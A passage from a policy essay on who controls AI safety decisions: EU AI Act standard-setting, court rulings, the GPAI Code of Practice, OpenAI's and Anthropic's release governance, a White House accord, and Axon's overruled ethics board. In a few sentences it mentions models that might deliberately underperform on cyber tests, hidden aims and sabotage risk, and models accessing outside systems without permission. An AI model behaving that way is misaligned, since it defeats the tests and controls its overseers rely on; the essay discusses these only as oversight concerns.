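The second change also affects when comments are addressed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if the organisations skipped the Formal Vote, JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability charity noticed during the enquiry that a test for bias ignored disabled applicants. Under the normal procedure, the working group could correct the test before the Formal Vote. Under the shorter procedure, the standard would be published uncorrected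 after a positive enquiry vote, and the charity would have to wait for the second version.

National bodies that share the charity's concern would have to vote against the whole draft, because they might not get another vote. Some drafts that would have passed after a round of corrections could therefore fail because of the shortcut.

The leaders of several standards projects objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on their letter asking CEN and CENELEC to restore the normal process. The leaders argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several committee members feared the measures could undermine consensus.

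The boards replied that they had to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus, and that they wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They had consulted institutional partners and the four accredited organisations with reserved places. The drafting group would consist of people already doing the work, the working groups would see its drafts, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They described the measures as exceptional and temporary but gave no end date.

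The project leaders have the better argument about consensus. A working group that receives a draft for information and comments does not have to agree to it, so a small group could settle a disputed threshold before most experts could object. It is less clear that the boards broke any rules, since they said that each draft would follow the normal route into the enquiry, where national bodies could still reject it.

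The boards changed who drafted the standards and how many votes the drafts had to pass. A rule barring the boards from technical decisions would not have stopped this, because they did not rewrite any standard themselves. Depending on who was in the drafting group, these changes could affect the result as much as an amendment would, and outsiders would find them much harder to trace.

In response, JTC 21's chair prepared a plan to carry out the decisions while taking the experts' concerns into account. The Commission was unlikely to help the experts, since it had itself urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delays. According to the December edition of ETUC's newsletter, Commission officials told a meeting of JTC 21 in Copenhagen that they supported the boards. They also promised to assess every requested standard before its enquiry rather than wait for the finished text. If the Commission finds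 a problem at that stage, the experts can fix it before the national bodies vote.

This makes it hard to say who should answer for the result, and if a rushed standard turned out to be dangerous, the Commission and the organisations' boards could each reasonably blame the other. The Commission pressed for speed but calls the organisations' procedures an internal matter, while the boards that set those procedures say they were responding to an urgent need created by the law.

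### Where the standards stood in late 2026

JTC 21 presented a new calendar at the Copenhagen meeting, with strict time limits for dealing with comments. Progress since then has been slower than planned:

| Standard | Plan in December 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry closes on 22 January | Published by July |
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | Enquiry draft dated May, unpublished in July |
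| Conformity assessment | Start the enquiry by February | Still a draft in July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Start the enquiry on 23 January | Split into three drafts, unpublished in July |
| Cybersecurity | Finish dealing with comments by the end of January | Still a draft in July |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives the July positions and lists the standards on bias and datasets as drafts. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national bodies about five months after its planned completion.

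The published standard, EN 18286, covers how a company organises its quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A company that follows it is still not presumed to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data or cybersecurity.

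The working group had unanimously agreed the text of this standard on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting opened, so the small drafting group can't take credit for it. Unanimity may have been easier to reach because a quality management system mostly concerns procedures, while a standard on bias has to define how much unfairness is too much.

The deadline that justified the shortcuts has also moved. In November 2025, about a month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available. The resulting law set fixed dates instead. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2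 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

By falling behind schedule, JTC 21, a private committee, thus helped to postpone a public law. Nobody gave it the power to do that, and there is no good evidence that its members slowed down on purpose. But a company that wanted the rules delayed would have learned that it can gain time by prolonging an argument about a standard. The boards now have time to restore the Formal Vote for the remaining drafts, since the first of the new dates is more than a year away.

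### What two court rulings changed

A 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for the Commission to treat harmonised standards as private documents. The case, *James Elliott Construction*, was a dispute between an Irish builder and the supplier of stone that had damaged a building. The court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, so the court can interpret it. It relied partly on the Commission's detailed monitoring of the organisations that write standards.

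The Ombudsman asked the Commission how this fitted with its earlier statement that it was not responsible for the technical content. The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, but maintained that the content belongs to the standards organisations. It also listed improvements it had made after the ruling, such as a new template for requests and guidance for officials who check standards. One of these, a handbook on European standardisation, carries a document number from 2015, the year before the ruling.

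Under *James Elliott*, a court can interpret a standard for the people it affects, but the ruling doesn't give them a vote on the standard or a simple way to challenge the experts' choice of threshold. Its main effect on accountability has probably been indirect, because the Commission has a reason to read drafts more closely when it can expect legal challenges.

The second ruling concerned public access to standards. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, so people could have to pay to read rules that applied to them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that an overriding public interest justified disclosing standards that form part of EU law.

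The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard forms part of EU law only after it is cited, so the duty to disclose does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also says that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, people can request the quality management standard now that it has been cited, but not the records that would show who argued for a weaker version.

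The Commission may not be able to find out who employs the experts either. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that it had no documents recording the experts' affiliations. An authority with a duty to monitor in detail would usually want to know whether the people it monitors work for the companies that must follow the resulting standards.

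The European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. Following her inquiry, she asked the Commission in November to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding, so only a new law or another court case could force the Commission to publish these documents.

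### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risks, such as helping people carry out large cyberattacks. These duties were due to apply from August 2025, too soon for a harmonised standard. Article 56 therefore required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to help draw up a code of practice.

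The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up. They could comment on drafts and attend meetings, but they had no vote, and the chairs decided what to change. The chairs did not have to reach consensus, so a group of companies could not block the text as it might block an ISO ballot. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May.

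The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assessed whether the code adequately covered the Act's requirements, and approved it on 1 August. They received a finished text and could find it adequate or inadequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Act would have let the Commission write common rules of its own. But the Commission's AI Office had appointed the chairs and run the process, so the Commission had many chances to influence the text before judging it.

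Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against lobbying, reported in April 2025 that model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Many other participants were limited to larger meetings, where they could submit questions online and vote for each other's questions with emojis. The chairs had good reason to meet developers, who had information they needed, but the meetings also gave developers a chance to argue in private for weaker commitments.

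The second draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of risks that they could choose to consider, which drew particular criticism, including protests from members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final code names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

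The timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. Some of the chairs may have thought that discrimination was better handled through the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Anyone could compare the published drafts and ask for an explanation. JTC 21's working drafts, however, are confidential, so a similar change to a standard on bias could go unnoticed outside the committee.

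The code has a weaker legal status than a cited standard. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but under the Act only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Developers that don't sign have to show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The code also leaves the most contentious decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the developers, who set their own criteria and explain them to the AI Office. In a test of whether models can break into computer networks, one company could hold back a model that broke into 30 per cent of simulated networks, while another could set its limit at 60 per cent. The chairs finished the code in less than a year partly because they did not have to agree on a figure. JTC 21 has a harder job, because the Commission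 wants its tests to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the Commission a panel of up to 60 experts to advise it on general-purpose models. The Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI developers.

Under Article 90, as passed in 2024, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, or that the model meets the conditions for the extra duties on systemic-risk models. An alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. For instance, if the panel learned that a model already on sale could break into hospital networks without human help, it could send an alert without waiting for the Commission to ask its opinion.

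The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself, or require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use these powers, so an alert does not oblige it to investigate. If it takes measures, it must inform the AI Board. The article sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the Commission to publish the alert or explain to the panel why it did nothing.

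Article 90 therefore requires the panel to give the Commission reasons for raising an alarm, but does not require the Commission to give reasons for ignoring it. By contrast, Meta has promised to answer its Oversight Board within 60 days. A similar deadline would leave the final decision with the Commission. If the Commission also published its reply, without details useful to attackers, the AI Board and the European Parliament could ask why it had not acted.

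## Safety councils and board committees inside AI developers

An AI developer decides whether to sell a model, though the EU's scientific panel can warn the Commission about one that is already on sale. Inside a company, employees usually act as the expert group, and executives can override them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each put another body above the executives. A committee of OpenAI's directors can stop a release, while a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors but has no direct power over releases.

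### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's main policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards a model needs. Under the version of April 2025, a decision to release a model involves three groups:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the group then judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release.
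2. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
3. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decision.

The advisory group therefore has much less protection than the experts at ISO or IEEE. Outside experts have an even smaller role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy from May 2026, says that the company "may" ask independent experts to help the advisory group assess a release, so consulting them is optional. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced security practitioners would advise OpenAI's teams and work closely with them. These practitioners could tell the company whether its simulated networks are realistic, but as advisers they could not stop a release.

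The people who make these decisions have a lot of room for judgment. The Frontier Governance Framework divides the danger of cyberattacks into three tiers and describes each in words instead of setting a score. A model reaches the highest tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI decides which tier a model has reached by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This lets the company allow for flawed tests, and it says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. But an outsider could check a numerical threshold, such as breaking into 30 per cent of simulated networks, much more easily than whether "many" critical systems were at risk.

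OpenAI has not settled on any tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, so if the advisory group thought a model was dangerously manipulative, it could not point to a threshold the model had crossed. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also states a public purpose. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

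According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, OpenAI might have a rule to hold back any model that breaks into at least 30 per cent of the simulated networks in a test. If a new model broke into only 25 per cent, the committee could still stop its release if it suspected that the model had deliberately done badly. Nothing in OpenAI's undertakings lets the committee release a model that executives want to hold back.

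The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI adds a second power by requiring a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve is stronger than a power to halt, because a release that needs approval can't go ahead if the committee does nothing. The word "effective" leaves some doubt about whether every release needs the committee's agreement beforehand, which depends on the contract. OpenAI has to send the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require the company to publish it.

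The committee's chair, Zico Kolter when the restructuring took effect, cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of its board and board committees as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The undertakings require only the chair and one other director of the nonprofit to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. The committee's other members can sit on both boards, so most of the people who supervise the company for the nonprofit can also help run it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

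On safety and security issues, OpenAI's company directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. A person on both boards therefore has the same duty on each when the subject is safety. Directors who sit on both must also take annual training on their duties, although the company's own chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers.

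The rule is strict, but somebody has to decide which issues are about safety. A proposal to delay a launch because a model attacked a hospital's network is clearly about safety. But a proposal to cut the safety testers' computing power by a tenth could appear in the board papers as an ordinary budget item, and directors could then weigh it against profit.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

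Most companies can abolish a safety committee whenever they like. OpenAI has less freedom because it began as a charity. It was incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware in 2015 and held charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say when it wanted to restructure. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI then changed the plan to keep the nonprofit in control. After OpenAI accepted her conditions, Jennings did not object to the final version.

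Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so at least one public official can act for people who own no shares. Meta's Oversight Board has no equivalent official to represent users harmed by the company's decisions.

The California memorandum gives the attorney general several ways to monitor the company. Senior managers must be available to meet officials every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material loss of its rights over the company's board, or a move out of California. For these four matters, the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

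Changes to the Safety and Security Committee's powers are not among the four. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of a material change, but the memorandum does not specify how many days. Notice does not carry a veto, so if the committee were to lose its say over internal use of new models, for example, officials who objected would have to go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. They would have a reasonable argument, since the memorandum states that the committee "will continue to have" its authority to halt releases. OpenAI could reply that a clause about notice of changes makes little sense unless changes are possible.

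The attorneys general also don't review releases. No clause specifically requires OpenAI to tell them when leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice or when the committee halts a release. An official could ask at a quarterly meeting, but would first have to know there was something to ask about.

Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot rewrite it alone as it can its own policies. It could still ask for weaker terms. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI did so because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. This is speculation, but such difficulty is the most likely occasion for a request. An attorney general would be under pressure if a large employer threatened to leave the state, and a successor with other priorities might agree to weaker terms.

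### What OpenAI records and publishes

If OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model, its Frontier Governance Framework requires it to document why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. For the cyber test, OpenAI might write that a model was acceptable because it could not attack networks that had current security updates. If the model later became able to, everyone with access to the document would know that the justification no longer held. Few of the written rationales described earlier state such conditions.

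OpenAI does not promise to publish the whole justification. It writes a report on each model the framework covers and publishes details of its assessments at launch. At least every six months, it considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip an update if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The framework does not require the company to tell the public when leadership goes against the advisory group.

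The company can also change the framework. The advisory group, the heads of the safety teams and executives can propose updates, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which falls short of requiring its approval. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. It could therefore loosen a tier on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its explanation at the end of the month. However, the committee would know about the change and could use its separate power to halt the release.

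The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, also exercise oversight for EU purposes and receive material updates. The framework doesn't set out what happens if they consider a model too dangerous and the American committee does not.

OpenAI wrote this framework to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and covers practices that go beyond the law. The company therefore has a legal reason to keep some kind of framework, but it still defines the tiers and judges which one a model has reached.

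### Anthropic's policy and its many versions

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. The company keeps the old versions online and marks the changes in most of the new ones, so anyone can see what it has tightened or relaxed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, rewrote the policy around two kinds of published document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed. At the same time, the company expanded the reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether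 something might be a breach.

An episode from 2024 illustrates the weakness of a policy that a company can rewrite. The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to test its models' dangerous capabilities every three months, and it finished one round three days late. Anthropic disclosed the delay, judged that it posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months in the next version. Its reason was that rushing makes the tests worse, which may well be true. But Anthropic made all of these decisions itself, whereas an outside body could have excused the delay and kept the three-month deadline.

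Who makes the judgment matters more as the tests become less decisive. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a full case that the model was safe despite the risk of hidden aims. Anthropic admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, but nobody outside the company had to agree that the model was below the threshold.

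Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has helped check such judgments. Version 3.2 lets the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects, and it requires the company to brief the trust regularly. This fixes one problem with auditors, because Anthropic can't choose a friendly reviewer without the trust's agreement. The changes did not include a power to stop a release if the reviewer finds the report inadequate. Another update that month clarified that the company also decides whether to pause development, and may do so whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one.

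### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. The company created a special Class T stock that lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined.

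Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and leadership. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If executives planned to release a model that the trustees believed could break into hospital networks, the trustees would have to persuade their chosen directors to intervene, or remove them and elect others. Those directors could then order a delay or replace Amodei. This would probably take too long if the release were three days away. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, could halt a release itself.

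Anthropic's trust is more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit board. Its trustees should have no financial stake, while OpenAI's nonprofit directors can also be directors of the business. A trust that can replace most of a board also has influence before it uses that power, because directors who want to keep their seats will listen to it. But that influence depends on the trustees knowing enough to object. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi argues that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

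Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan will have dealt with regulators who refuse to approve dangerous products, which is relevant experience. But neither man comes from AI research, so they would rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain a cyber test.

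The trust is meant to make Anthropic's board more independent of the company, but its control of a majority of the board has also let an executive help choose board candidates. Because of that control, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

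Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its public purpose. If a three-month delay would cost billions of dollars, they could lawfully weigh that cost against the danger to hospitals, which OpenAI's directors could not do if they accepted that the delay was a safety issue. Anthropic does warn investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

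### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post that collected public statements about the trust, quoted the lawyers' description of this as "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. The post also noted that the company, and groups of stockholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement.

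The size of the supermajority matters a great deal. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), it could be reached before November 2025 either with 75 per cent of certain voting shares or with majorities of particular groups of stockholders. This comes from an automated check of a source, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, holders of just over a quarter of those voting shares could have blocked the first route. Fortune called the investors' power a "kill switch" in June 2026, the month Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The paper it was reporting on still described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's.

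The prospectus that followed describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9 per cent on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company for the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with few other votes |
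| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited special matters only |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it |

Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder has one vote, so four of them can outvote all public investors on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders include the chief executive and the president. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* concludes that public shareholders do not have the final say on those matters or on the board majority.

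On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. thezvi adds that one of the seats in the trust's majority works differently from the rest, which could matter if the majority is narrow. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has given away most of her shares gains less personally from a rushed launch, but she may still want the shares to be worth more to the charity.

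This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors, who are perhaps the most likely to object when a safety measure costs money, but it gives less protection against the founders, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. The founders have a better claim to this power than most executives, since they quit OpenAI together in 2020 and have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. But they also face strong commercial pressure. According to thezvi, the prospectus presents using AI to build better AI as the core business plan, and says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Trustees who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the plan the founders had used to raise money.

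The Class F and Class E shares expire after enough founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, so investors could not replace the whole board in one election. The trust would then have the strongest position in the company. If somebody else obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose, but those provisions require directors to strike a balance, and the new holder could choose directors who would strike it differently.

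### What six companies promised the White House

The White House accord of September 2026 asks other developers for something similar to a safety committee. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose xAI business makes the Grok models. Microsoft is not one of them. CNA reported that officials met the six on 3 December to set dates:

| Date | What each company should have done |
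|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for internal controls, including ones to ensure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

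The commitment on the committee has the weakest wording, since the companies only "will aim to" have it meet. The committee will also have little to review at its first meeting. The minimum standards are due the same day, and an auditor hired on 31 December would have had one month to examine models that a company may have spent more than a year building. The first meeting will probably be about plans, so a second one in the summer would be a better test.

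OpenAI and Anthropic already have committees that might qualify as independent, though the White House statement did not define the term. A strict definition could exclude members of OpenAI's committee who also sit on the company's board. A committee that met specifically about AI models could make more difference at Google and Meta, whose directors oversee huge advertising businesses. It would at least let the auditor report to someone other than the executives who had approved the release.

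The accord gives the committee no power over the agreed release dates. If the committee found in January that a company's models had entered outside systems without permission, it could report this to the full board, but the board could choose not to act.

### Which powers a company can take back

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | The accord's signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff, the trust and external reviewers | An internal team and an external auditor |
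| Who decides on a release | Leadership | Management, under its own policy | Each company |
| Who can reverse the decision | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt it | The board, most of which the trust elects | Each company's own board |
| What becomes public | Details of risk assessments, and changes to the framework with reasons | Risk Reports, safety goals and changes to the policy | The planned process for internal controls |
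| Who else can enforce the arrangement | The attorneys general | Some stockholders, under the trust agreement | Nobody |

Very little of this internal governance is based directly on law. Laws in California and the EU give OpenAI reasons to publish a framework, and state law gives attorneys general authority over charities. None of these laws creates a Safety Advisory Group or a Long-Term Benefit Trust, or specifies who inside a company must approve a release.

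The strongest internal powers rest on charters and contracts. A company writes its own charter, but courts enforce it and managers cannot amend it alone. The trust's right to elect directors comes from Anthropic's charter. At OpenAI, the charter limits what directors may consider on safety, a contract with the nonprofit gives the committee its approval right, and the memorandum with California reinforces both. The nonprofit's board created the power to halt a release in September 2024 and could presumably have reversed that decision without asking anyone. Since October 2025, it has had to notify the attorney general before any material change and might have to defend the change in court.

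The other arrangements exist only in company policy. OpenAI can change who sits on the Safety Advisory Group, what the tiers mean and how much of its reasoning it publishes. Anthropic can change its thresholds and the timing of its tests, and could use the next version of its policy to take back the trust's right to approve external reviewers. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute over one reviewer. Moving the right into the charter or the trust agreement would be safer, because executives could not then remove it by revising the policy.

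## Cases in which companies overrode or dissolved their advisers

A company can escape unwelcome advice by rewriting its policy, ignoring the policy or closing down the group that gave the advice. The best-documented examples come from Axon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In one of them, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive and then had to take him back. They were a governing board rather than advisers, but the episode is a good test of how much formal power matters in practice.

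### Axon's Taser drones

Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside academics, campaigners and former police officers. The board could advise on products but not approve them, according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon promised to let members discuss any technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering it, and to consult them before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. It paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. In MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*, one member said that the board couldn't force anyone at Axon to do anything, and that its power was "the ability to speak".

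In 2021 Axon told its AI ethics board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser closer. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea and designed a small trial with strict conditions, such as a lock that would keep the weapon from firing until a supervisor had approved the shot. The board then voted eight to four against even this trial. The four supporters thought the conditions were strict enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The eight opponents doubted that the country's 18,000 police agencies would enforce the conditions.

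Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its vote, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. He was responding to the shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in which 21 children and teachers died. The board had never evaluated drones in schools. Axon told board members about the plan shortly before the announcement, and they objected strongly. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

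Smith first argued that drones could protect schools from shootings much as sprinklers protect them from fires. After the criticism began, he said the announcement was meant to start a conversation, and he regretted that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions (Fortune, 2022). Police Magazine quoted him admitting that the company had moved quickly and calling the school drone "an idea, not a product". That distinction helps Axon's case a little, because part of its promise covered only product launches. But the other part applied as soon as Axon was considering a risky technology, and Smith had already given a possible delivery date. Briefing members just before the public announcement barely counts as discussing with them whether to go ahead.

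Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had accepted being "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had opposed the trial, so at least one of the nine had voted for it.

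The resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the vote had not done, but they also ended the members' access to Axon's plans. In September 2022 the company announced a new advisory council. Axon calls it independent, but one of the company's executive vice-presidents leads it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

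Axon also kept working on the idea, and in 2023 it bought a Belgian drone maker. It told shareholders that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of the fatal shootings it had analysed, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The company had not shipped any Taser drones by the time of its 2022–23 annual report. In October 2026, Smith told police leaders that the new council's recommendations had not always been easy to hear, and that Axon preferred to learn about concerns early (Police1, *Axon CEO Rick Smith urges police leaders to help shape the future*, 2026). Outsiders can't check these claims unless the council publishes its recommendations and Axon's replies.

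### Advice that held back a product for six years

Axon had followed the same board's advice in 2019. The board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, particularly because it performed unequally across races and genders. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Smith later said that police agencies had wanted the feature, so the company probably gave up some sales.

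The board also had smaller successes. Axon disconnected a feature from Axon Citizen, its tool for collecting evidence from the public, partly because the board worried about the anonymity of people who reported police misconduct (Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*). Axon also withdrew a tool for gathering data from social media.

The commitment on face recognition lasted until December 2025, when Axon began a trial on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) presented the 2019 decision as a pause made because the technology was not ready. In an Associated Press report carried by the Daily Herald, Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith replied that the trial was early field research, not a product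 launch.

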